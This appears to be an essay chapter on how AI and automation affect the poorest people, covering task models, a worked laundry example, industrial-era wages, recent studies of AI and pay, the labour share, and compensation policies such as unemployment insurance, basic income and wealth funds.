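**Can people contest decisions about them?** Leo XIV wrote that when algorithms influence credit, hiring or access to services, the decisions should be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". A formal right of appeal is weak evidence that people can contest decisions. It is better to find out who can reverse a decision, how long this takes, how often it happens, and whether the person has anything to live on in the meantime. An appeal that takes a year is nearly useless to somebody with no savings whose payments have stopped, so systems that look for benefit fraud are an especially important case. A small number of appeals can mean that the decisions are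 good or that people have given up. The test also applies to private companies, for example when a platform closes a labeller's account and no human will look at her complaint.

**Do they receive reasons?** This follows from Rawls's duty to explain oneself when overruling someone's claims. In *Manna*, the robots always give the residents a reason for turning back, such as construction, a flash flood or a rabid dog, but they seem to make the reasons up. A government could just as easily satisfy the duty in form only. A reason counts only if it is the real one and is specific enough for the person to dispute. "Your score was too low" fails if nobody will say what went into the score. An auditor can check this by comparing the explanations people received with the records of how the office or company decided.

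**Do they share in the gains?** For a country, we can compare growth in the lowest incomes with growth in total income over the same years, and for a single supply chain, the worker's pay with the price of the contract. In the case *Time* reported, the worker's share was $2 out of $12.50, or 16 per cent, although Sama also had other staff and costs to cover. Rawls's two statements give a weaker version of the test, that people who have little must not end up with less so that others can have more, and a stronger one, that they must gain too. Free or cheaper services can be a real gain, but they should be counted separately from income because people can't use them to pay the rent.

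**Is their standing independent of their output?** One test is what people lose along with a job, apart from the wage. The narrator of *Manna* loses his home and his freedom of movement the same afternoon the system dismisses him. Real losses are smaller but can still be serious. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, and in many countries a migrant worker who loses a job can also lose the right to stay. Another test is how a country treats people who have never been able to work. It may treat an unemployed programmer well because it expects her to be productive again soon. Its treatment of a severely disabled adult, who may never produce anything an employer would pay for, is better evidence of whether people there have to earn their standing.

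## What automation does to jobs and pay at the bottom

Most households live mainly on wages, so automation often first affects poor people through the work they do or are trying to find. Economists usually trace its effects with a *task model*, in which every job is a bundle of tasks and each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) separates three effects. The *displacement* effect is that people have less to do when a machine takes over a task. The *productivity* effect is that the product gets cheaper, so customers buy more and the firm needs more people for the remaining tasks. The *reinstatement* effect is that, over time, firms come up with new tasks that people do better than machines.

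### Eight workers in a laundry

Suppose a laundry washes sheets for hotels. A load takes an hour of work, with 20 minutes each for washing, ironing and folding. The workers earn $15 an hour. If the laundry has no other costs and makes no profit, it charges $15 a load. Hotels send 300 loads a week, which is enough work for eight full-time workers.

Then somebody invents a folding machine. Each load now needs only 40 minutes of work, or $10 in wages, plus the cost of the machine. In the table, a 1 per cent price cut brings in roughly 1.5 per cent more loads.

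| | Price per load | Loads a week | Sales | Hours of work | Wages | Wages as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $15 | 300 | $4,500 | 300 | $4,500 | 100% |
| Machine costs $4 a load | $14 | 330 | $4,620 | 220 | $3,300 | 71% |
| Machine costs $1 a load | $11 | 480 | $5,280 | 320 | $4,800 | 91% |
| $4 machine, plus mending | $17.75 | 330 | $5,858 | 303 | $4,538 | 77% |

With the $4 machine, business grows by a tenth but about two of the eight jobs disappear. With the $1 machine, so many more hotels send out their sheets that the laundry needs slightly more workers than before. The machine folds the same way in both cases, so whether workers gain or lose depends on whether the number of loads passes 450, the point at which 40 minutes a load adds up to 300 hours.

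In the last row, the laundry with the $4 machine also starts mending torn sheets. The mending takes 15 minutes a load, and hotels pay $3.75 extra for it. The added work brings the hours back to about where they started.

Wages fall as a share of sales in every row with a machine, even where total wages rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation on its own always has this effect within an industry. It also tends to lower the *labour share*, the part of a country's national income that goes to workers.

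Low pay makes the bad outcome more likely. The $4 machine replaces $5 worth of folding, so the price falls by only 7 per cent. If laundry workers earned $45 an hour, the same machine would replace $15 worth of folding, and the price would fall by 24 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that demand for labour is most likely to fall when the workers are low-paid and the machine is only slightly better than they are. Low pay gives a worker some protection, because her employer has less reason to buy the machine. But if he buys it anyway, she is less likely to benefit from the growth that follows.

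What happens to the two workers who leave depends on the other jobs in town. If other employers pay $15 an hour, the two may lose only a few weeks' wages. If nobody else is hiring, they will offer to work for less, and the six who stayed may have to accept less too. Gandhi feared something like this for India's villages.

### Spinners, weavers and Engels' pause

In Britain's textile industry, automation first increased demand for hand weavers and then cut their pay, all within about fifty years. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, so weaving boomed from about 1780 to 1800 and took in many former spinners. Then factories adopted power looms, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than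 halved between 1806 and 1820.

In 1819, the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later, he reversed that view in a new chapter of his *Principles*.

In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider gives good reason to doubt the economists who watched the boom in weaving and thought the loss of hand-spinning had been painless. He estimates that hand-spinning had employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, nearly all of them women. There were no unemployment statistics, so he compared what travellers and officials wrote about women's work in particular places. Around 1770, the writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered an official survey about poor relief in 1834, 34 per cent had little or irregular work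 for women and another 14 per cent had none. The new factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

The spinners' work disappeared, and much of the new work that appeared presumably went to other people in other places, so a woman in a Suffolk village gained little from a weaving boom in Lancashire.

National figures look less dramatic but still rather bleak. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage by only 12 per cent. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen argues that new technology first raised profits, owners invested those profits, and wages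 caught up once there was enough capital.

Other economic historians disagree about the size of the gap and its cause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the growth in output per worker at 38 or 39 per cent, and notes that Allen's own price index gives an 18 per cent rise in wages. He also finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Cotton cloth and other British products became cheaper relative to the things workers bought, so wages could keep up with the value of workers' output without buying much more. On his account, the main problem was slow productivity growth. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the stagnant wages to rapid population growth rather than to owners taking the gains.

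These objections weaken the case for treating the Industrial Revolution as a forecast for AI. They give us less reason to take a brighter view of how workers lived, since even on Crafts's preferred figures, wages rose by only about 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. He cites two higher estimates, of 35 and 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but sees no good reason to prefer them. We also can't learn much from average wages about former spinners who no longer earned a wage.

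### American wages since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo's later paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), gives the best-known estimate for recent decades. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the US. For each group, they estimated how much of its work machines had taken over, based on how many of its members did routine jobs in industries that were automating quickly. They concluded that automation accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. They estimated that it lowered real wages by 8.8 per cent for men who hadn't finished high school and by 2.3 per cent for women who hadn't.

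"Wage structure" here means differences in pay between the groups, so the estimate doesn't explain why two people in the same group earn different amounts. The estimate also depends on measuring automation accurately, which is hard to do from industry statistics. But the losses were concentrated among people with the least schooling, and their pay fell in real terms, not only relative to graduates.

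Reinstatement was too weak to make up for this. In their earlier paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found faster displacement and slower creation of new tasks over the previous thirty years than in the decades before. Even so, 18 per cent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that had not existed before 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* These jobs pay more because they require new and scarce expertise, which is good for people who have it or can get it, but someone who used to fold sheets may not be able to get it. New tasks can therefore restore the total demand for labour while doing little for the people machines replaced.

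### Generative AI and the weaker worker

Early evidence on generative AI, by contrast, suggested that it helped less skilled workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, notes that agents with two months' experience did about as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so in effect it passed their methods on to beginners.

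Everyone in that study had the same job, which leaves out most differences in education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run outside any company to include those differences. The researchers recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant running on GPT-4.1. They compared participants with and without the assistant, and also compared people who had completed more than half of a degree after high school with people who had not.

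Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which shrank the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139.

Participants then answered more questions about the problem without the assistant. Among the less educated, those who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations, but they were again clearly behind the more educated. Cruces and colleagues also found that people who relied heavily on the assistant could write a good reply with little effort, but did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the task. So AI seems to have helped people mainly while they were using it, though it also taught some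 of them a little.

Not every study finds that weaker performers gain most. Cruces and colleagues cite one in which small-business owners in Kenya received advice from an AI assistant. Owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost, so revenues and profits did not rise on average. The results may differ from those for support agents because business owners have to decide which advice to follow, whereas support agents mostly choose among replies that have worked before.

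### Novices and poor people

A weak performer in one of these studies may be quite well off. Cruces and colleagues also describe an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, in which access to AI improved the work of those who had started in the bottom half by about 43 per cent and that of those in the top half by 17 per cent. A below-average consultant at that firm is far from the bottom of any society. A new support agent earns much less, but her inexperience is temporary, and she would have caught up with experienced colleagues in six months anyway.

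The Argentine experiment comes closer to studying the least fortunate, but even in its less educated group, everyone had finished high school, had access to a personal computer and had joined an online survey panel.

The poorest households often have no job for AI to improve. A full-time job at $10 an hour pays $20,800 a year, more than the $20,010 that an American household at the 10th percentile had in 2025. Few households below that level can include anyone with steady full-time work. Their members are more likely to be retired, disabled, unemployed or working short hours. For them, it matters more whether automation makes jobs easier to get, and what happens to benefits and prices, than whether it helps workers answer customers faster.

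### Why catching up need not raise pay

Suppose an experienced support agent resolves three problems an hour and earns $24, while a novice resolves two and earns $16. The employer pays both agents $8 per problem resolved. With an AI assistant, the novice resolves 2.6 problems an hour and the experienced agent still resolves three.

If the employer kept paying $8 a problem, the novice would earn $20.80 an hour. But because many people can now do her work after two months' training, he may be able to keep paying her $16 an hour. Each problem she resolves then costs him about $6.15. The experienced agent would have to accept $18.46 an hour to be equally good value. The pay gap would shrink from $8 to about $2.50 without anyone earning more than before.

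Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that automation's effect on jobs and pay depends on which tasks are automated. If the simple tasks are automated, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. If the difficult tasks are automated, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Knowing the streets was a valuable skill until satellite navigation made it unnecessary, which led to "lower wages, but many more drivers".

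Drivers who had spent years learning the streets lost out, but some of the new drivers may have come from worse jobs or from no job at all. By maximin, the change could therefore be an improvement even though the average driver earns less.

So far, little of the gain from chatbots has appeared in pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers, and matched their answers to government records of earnings. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, people who used chatbots earned no more than comparable people who didn't. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The result was the same among people who used chatbots daily and said they were much more productive. Eighty-five per cent of users said they spent the time they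 saved on other work tasks.

Chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations, often into office support or IT support. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to affect the average. AI may not be the reason they did well, since people who use new tools and change occupations may be more ambitious than others.

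One projection is much better for low-paid workers. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built a model of the American labour market in which AI can take tasks over, speed them up or make them easier. In their middle scenario, the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 per cent, and average wages rise by 28 per cent. The fall in inequality comes almost entirely from tasks becoming easier, which lets less skilled people compete for jobs they couldn't do before.

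That version assumes everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt allowed for slower adoption by less skilled workers, the ratio still fell by 15 per cent, but the average gain shrank to 0.3 per cent. Much of that narrowing would then probably come from lower wages further up the pay scale. Their inputs are also uncertain, because they used language models to rate how far AI can do each task.

### The dispute over entry-level hiring

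Some young people may never get the chance to be novices. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. They sorted occupations by *exposure*, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in less exposed occupations rose by about 10 per cent. The number in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones.

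A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. More experienced workers show no similar gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of AI causing job losses across the whole economy.

Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others blamed overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic, or remote work. Leigh cites research that argues employers avoid new recruits because people who work from home are hard to train and supervise. He also mentions an Australian government report that found entry-level employment had mostly held up.

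Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. It has also kept growing well after interest rates peaked. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

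The Danish records allow a more direct test, because Humlum and Vestergaard know which workplaces encouraged their staff to use chatbots. They found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but employers that encouraged chatbots had cut early-career employment no more than other employers. If chatbots had replaced junior staff, the decline should have been larger at the employers that encouraged them.

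This is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the early part of the American gap. It is weaker evidence about the later part, because the Danish records end in December 2024 and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Comparing employers can also miss effects that reach all of them. A firm that never adopts a chatbot may still stop hiring trainees because a competitor with one has taken its customers, or because its managers expect to need fewer people soon. AI probably explains some of the widening since 2025, but nobody can yet say how much.

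Most of the young people in the dispute are not among the least fortunate either. Many have degrees and will probably find work. The risk for poorer people is that graduates who can't get office jobs will take shop or warehouse jobs that would otherwise have gone to people with fewer qualifications. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

### Low-paid workers and people without work

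There is little direct evidence on the bottom of the labour market. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a June survey by the polling company Ipsos of 1,533 Americans in the workforce. Half of the workers without a college degree who earned less than $50,000 never used AI at work, while 80 per cent of college graduates used it at least occasionally. Among white-collar workers, 54 per cent used it at least monthly, compared with 21 per cent of blue-collar workers. If AI helps weaker workers most, many of those who might benefit aren't using it, though some workers, such as cleaners, may have no use for a chatbot.

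Expectations followed a similar pattern. Forty-six per cent of workers with a college degree thought AI would improve their job, compared with 19 per cent of those with a high school education. Ten per cent of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace them altogether, twice the share among high earners. Twelve per cent of Black workers expected this, compared with 4 per cent of white workers. Forty-one per cent of unemployed people thought AI was harming their line of work, compared with 27 per cent of those with jobs.

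These are opinions, and someone who can't find work may blame AI for a problem with another cause. Groundwork Collaborative campaigns on economic inequality, but Ipsos weighted the sample in the usual way. The $50,000 cutoff also includes many people well above the bottom fifth of earners.

Many workers whose jobs are exposed to AI could cope with losing them, so exposure alone is a poor guide to who will suffer. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, counted 37.1 million Americans in highly exposed occupations. About 26.5 million of them were in jobs whose holders were, on average, well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million were in jobs whose holders were, on average, poorly placed to do so, because of low savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of other jobs nearby. Like the spinners, this second group are mostly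 women (86 per cent), and most do clerical and administrative work. Chatbot users in Denmark were moving into the same kind of office work, so AI may be making these jobs both easier to get and less secure.

The harm from losing a job depends heavily on when it happens. In a 2011 study, the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who had worked for the same employer for at least three years and then lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following decades, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. These men had held steady jobs, so they were not the poorest workers, but their losses suggest that gradual automation in a strong labour market would do much less harm than sudden automation in a recession, even if the same number of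 jobs disappeared.

The consulting firm McKinsey expects automation by AI and robots to reduce demand for about 36 million American jobs by 2035, while growth elsewhere adds about 41 million (Gioino, 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*). These figures are forecasts based on assumptions. Although the total number of jobs would rise, about 11 million people may have to move into an entirely different occupation, and low-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as high-wage workers to be among them.

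Of the workers who may need to switch jobs, only about 14 per cent have a direct path into a growing job, with little retraining and no pay cut. Among those earning less than $38,000 a year, the figure is about 10 per cent, compared with almost 40 per cent in the highest wage bracket. The projected differences by race come mostly from the kinds of jobs people hold. Machines would take over about the same share of everyone's hours, but for Black and Latino workers more of those hours are in standardised tasks where employers would need fewer people.

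Althoff and Reichardt expect AI to help low-paid workers most, while McKinsey expects these workers to have the hardest time changing jobs. Both projections can be partly right. By making tasks easier, AI may open better jobs to people with few skills, but a 55-year-old packer with no savings needs income while she looks for one, and the new job may be in another city.

### Robots and manual work

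Many low-paid workers have so far had some protection from generative AI because chatbots can't do physical work such as cleaning a hotel room. Althoff and Reichardt project that manual skills will keep much of their value and that construction and manufacturing will become more important. This depends on machines staying worse at physical tasks than at reading and writing.

McKinsey's projection includes robots, and McKinsey expects displacement to be about as common in physical work as in office work, so doing physical work offers little protection. Gioino reports that physical work takes up 39 per cent of Latino workers' hours and 35 per cent of Black workers' hours, compared with 26 per cent for white workers. Latino workers hold 43 per cent of jobs as hand packers, 2.3 times their share of the workforce.

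Suppose a robot could do all the laundry's work for $14 a load. The price would fall by only a dollar, and all eight workers would lose their jobs. If the robot's cost later fell to $3 a load, hotels would save a great deal and send far more sheets, but the extra business would create no jobs in the laundry because the robot would do every task. The workers could gain only if the hotels or their guests spent the savings on something that still required human labor.

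Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". When a robot takes over one laundry, the workers can still look for jobs elsewhere. But if robots could also pack boxes, clean rooms and stock shelves, they would take over most of the work that people with little schooling now turn to when they lose a job.

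## Who owns the gains, and whether they reach people without work

When a robot takes over a laundry's work, the money that used to pay the workers goes partly to customers, through lower prices, and partly to whoever owns the robot. The owner may be the laundry or a company that rents the robot out. Leigh points out that factories bought their own electrical machinery and offices bought their own computers, but many businesses now get AI as a service from a small number of outside companies. If most banks, shops and law firms come to depend on the same few systems, those companies could in effect charge the whole economy a toll.

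People who lose their jobs can still gain from automation if goods get cheaper, if they own machines or company shares, or if someone gives them part of the gain. Most poor households own very little, and they can't live on lower prices alone.

### The American labour share

The labour share in US businesses outside farming was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947, though the figure is preliminary. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) put the peak at 66.2 per cent, in late 1960.

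The number is lower for the whole economy if we count only employees' pay and benefits. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6 per cent for the same quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 that workers receive less than half.

Neither figure means pay is falling. In the businesses the Bureau covers, hourly pay and benefits rose 1.0 per cent after inflation over the year, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent. But in an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point of income that moves from workers to owners is about $330 billion a year, or roughly $2,500 per household.

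AI can explain only part of the decline in labor's share of income. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. Some of the rise in capital's share also has little to do with machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the rise came from housing and from markups, the extra that firms charge above their costs when competition is weak.

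### Why automation raises the return to wealth

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how automation moves income from wages to wealth. Households in the model differ in skill. They earn wages and save, and their savings pay for the machines. Every household also has a 4.5 per cent chance each year of losing all its savings, which represents bankruptcies, deaths, and heirs who spend the family money. As in the task model, firms divide work into tasks, and automation increases the number that machines can do.

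Suppose that firms want more machines and fewer workers. Somebody has to save the money to pay for the machines. Because fortunes keep disappearing, people have to keep rebuilding them, starting from nothing but their wages. They will save that much only if saving pays better than before. So the return to wealth rises, and it stays high for as long as machines do the larger share of the work. The model's formula is

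r = ρ + p × σ × (capital's share of income, after wear and tear)

Here r is the yearly return to wealth, and ρ is the return at which households would keep their wealth constant. The risk of losing everything is p, and σ measures how reluctant people are to spend less now to spend more later. When p is 0.045 and σ is 2, a ten-percentage-point rise in capital's share raises the return by 0.9 points.

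If a family invests $100,000 and reinvests all the returns for 30 years, it ends up with about $660,000 at 6.5 per cent a year and about $850,000 at 7.4 per cent, so a small difference in the annual return adds about $190,000. A family that starts with no savings gains nothing from the higher return.

The higher return also leaves less for wages. When technology makes production cheaper, the gain goes either to workers or to the owners of machines:

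productivity gain = (labour share × rise in wages) + (capital share × rise in the cost of using machines)

Moll and colleagues assume that machines do the newly automated tasks 30 per cent more cheaply than people did, which raises productivity across the economy by 2.5 per cent. Owners of capital start with 34.5 per cent of total income. If the cost of using machines rises by 10 per cent, owners receive an extra 3.45 per cent of total income. That is more than the whole productivity gain, so average wages have to fall by about 1.5 per cent.

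In many textbook models, savers eventually supply as many machines as firms want without a lasting rise in the return on saving, so the whole gain goes to workers. The disagreement is therefore about how much more people save when saving pays better. Moll and colleagues assumed a fairly strong response, stronger than much of the evidence suggests, and still found that average wages fell slightly.

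### Households with no wealth

Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation in their model to match the fall in the US labour share between 1980 and 2014. Wages a quarter of the way up the pay scale fall by 10 per cent, while wages near the top rise by 7 per cent. Total income, which includes returns on savings, falls by 5 to 10 per cent in the bottom half, hardly changes between the middle and the 80th percentile, and rises by 55 per cent for the richest 0.1 per cent.

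Even poor households that save gain little from automation, because they hold safe assets, and in the model automation mainly raises the return on businesses. Only 6.6 per cent of the model's households can invest in businesses. Actual returns in the United States have also diverged. The return on safe assets fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, while returns on business capital have risen by 1 or 2 points since 1970.

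Actual American incomes followed a similar pattern, with little growth in the lower half and very fast growth at the top. But weaker competition or lower taxes on capital would have widened the gap at the top in the same way, so the match doesn't show that automation was the cause. Moll and colleagues also admit that top incomes change much more slowly in the model than in the data.

Everyone in the model has a job at some wage, so it probably understates the losses among the poorest if automation leaves many people without work. A household with neither wages nor savings would have no income unless the government paid it something.

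Other models suggest average wages could do better. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages while lowering the labour share, though wages in some sectors could fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages keep rising if owners add machines fast enough relative to how quickly automation spreads to new tasks. Otherwise, wages eventually collapse to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

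Automation could make people richer on average without helping the least fortunate. In a simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption and the total wage bill, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without it.

### When the winners can compensate the losers

In a 2019 chapter on AI and income distribution, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain that if a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, any technology that raised total output could leave everyone better off. Real taxes discourage some work and investment, so the gains have to be large enough to cover that loss as well as the compensation. The government also has to make the transfer, because the mere possibility of compensation doesn't help a worker who has lost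 her job.

In a hypothetical town of 100 households, 90 live on wages of $40,000 each, and the other ten own the businesses and receive $100,000 each, for a total of $4.6 million. Machines then take over the work of 30 households, and total income rises by a tenth to $5.06 million. The 60 households still in work keep their $40,000. The owners now receive $266,000 each, and the 30 households without work have no income.

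Restoring those 30 households to $40,000 would cost $1.2 million a year, nearly a quarter of the town's income. The owners have together gained $1.66 million, so they could pay it and still have $146,000 each.

If the tax also discourages some investment, each dollar that reaches a household without work costs the owners more than a dollar. The owners end up worse off than they were before the machines only if that extra cost exceeds 38 cents, which is the town's net gain of $460,000 divided by the workers' losses of $1.2 million. If the machines had raised total income by only 1 per cent, the limit would be less than 4 cents. So machines that are barely better than the people they replace do the most lasting harm, because they create too little new income to make up for the losses.

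A payment can also prevent destitution and still fall far short of compensation. The town could give each of the 30 households $15,000 for only $450,000 a year. Nobody would starve, but the lowest income in the town would have dropped from $40,000 to $15,000, and by maximin the town would be a worse place than before the machines arrived. (Cheaper goods would make up some of the difference.)

Korinek and Stiglitz suggested ways to limit the economic harm from taxation. A government can tax windfalls, such as a rise in the price of land, without discouraging much economic activity, because nobody had to do anything to produce them. It can also shorten patents, so that competition lowers prices sooner.

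The condition is much harder to meet across borders. Leigh notes that cheap machine expertise threatens countries that export services, such as India and the Philippines. If an AI system owned in California takes over a call centre's work in Manila, the Philippine government has to support the people who lose their jobs but can't easily tax those who profit.

### Insurance against losing work

Unemployment insurance is the oldest way to make such transfers, and Parr (2022) defends it on philosophical grounds in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*. He begins with a problem for Rawls. Suppose a government can afford either retraining or higher benefits for workers whom machines have replaced. Retraining leads to jobs with some responsibility, while benefits provide income. Rawls counts both such jobs and income as primary goods, but his principle doesn't specify how to weigh them against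 each other, so it often doesn't settle which option the government should choose.

Parr instead asks what insurance people would buy in a fair market, an approach he adapts from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone would have the same amount to spend and face the same prices. They would know the average risk of losing their work to a machine but not their own risk. The government should then provide at least the protection people would have bought and collect the premiums through taxes.

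He expects that nearly everyone would insure their income. But most people also value the skill, company and standing that come with a job, so they would want to insure against losing those too. He concludes that benefits aren't enough and that governments should also pay for retraining and adopt economic policies that create jobs. His argument relies only on what people want for themselves, so he doesn't have to claim that work is part of a good life for everyone.

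This seems a good argument as long as there are jobs to retrain for. But it is a guess about what people would buy, and Parr allows the government to follow the choices of the average buyer, who may be less worried about poverty than people close to it. The argument also becomes much weaker in practice as automation spreads, because retraining is of little use if machines can also do the new job, and a tax on wages can't support the unemployed once few people earn wages.

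Existing schemes protect fewer people than Parr's would. In recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received unemployment benefits, and most states stop paying after 26 weeks. People generally need a recent work record to qualify, which excludes school-leavers who have never been hired and many people who have been out of work for years.

### Basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It reaches people unemployment insurance misses, but the same budget gives each recipient less. Here is what $1.2 million a year would buy in the town if the owners paid for it and the tax discouraged nobody.

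| | Household without work | Household with work | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | $0 | $40,000 | $266,000 |
| Benefits for the 30 households without work | $40,000 | $40,000 | $146,000 |
| Equal payment to all 100 households | $12,000 | $52,000 | $158,000 |

With 30 households out of work, targeted benefits do far more for the worst off than equal payments to everyone, but the advantage shrinks as automation spreads. If machines took over all 90 jobs, giving $40,000 to each of the 90 households without work would cost $3.6 million, and including the owners would raise that to $4 million. The extra $400,000 would let the town stop checking who qualifies, so nobody would lose a payment because of an official's or a computer's mistake.

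Trials suggest that most people don't stop working when they receive such payments. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. They reported better well-being than the comparison group. They also worked about six days more over a year, although a change in the rules for other unemployed people makes that difference hard to interpret. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one or two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and improved access to food at first, but those effects had faded by the second year.

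The most relevant trial for the world's poorest is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly has been paying people in some villages about 75 cents a day and has promised to continue for 12 years. After two years, recipients were not working less overall, but many had moved from working for wages to running small businesses. They were also less likely to go hungry.

These results answer the objection that free money makes people idle, at least for modest sums, but they are weak evidence about an automated economy. Donors or existing budgets paid for the trials, so nobody observed the effect of the taxes a national scheme would need. The recipients could also still look for work. Twelve thousand dollars a year is a welcome addition to part-time wages, but someone who could never find a job would live very poorly on it.

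### Wealth funds and shared ownership

A government can also own some of the capital. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. Everyone gets the same amount, so the dividend matters most to the poorest Alaskans, but it isn't enough to live on. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

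Norway's fund is much larger. At the end of 2025 it held about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year through its ordinary budget and sends people no cheques from it, so the poorest benefit to the extent that they rely on public services and pensions.

A big country would find it very hard to copy this quickly. To pay 340 million Americans $12,000 a year each, a fund that spent 4 per cent of its value annually would need about $100 trillion, roughly three times the country's yearly output. A government could build a fund gradually by requiring large companies to issue new shares to it. If they issued 1 per cent a year, the fund would own about 18 per cent of each company after 20 years. That would help people in the 2040s, but it would be too late for somebody who loses her job in 2027.

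Rawls's property-owning democracy would share capital differently, by having citizens own it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that workers would have more control over their workplaces, and that no sharp division would exist between people who own capital and people who work. Rawls thought that under a capitalist welfare state, better-off citizens would keep trying to lower the minimum and impose work requirements on the poor. Wide ownership should be more secure than a benefit, because owners' income doesn't depend on each year's budget.

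The United States has taken a small step in this direction. A 2025 law gives $1,000 in an investment account to each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 per cent after inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, which rich parents can afford and poor ones mostly can't, so the accounts may widen the wealth gap. They also do nothing for adults who are out of work now.

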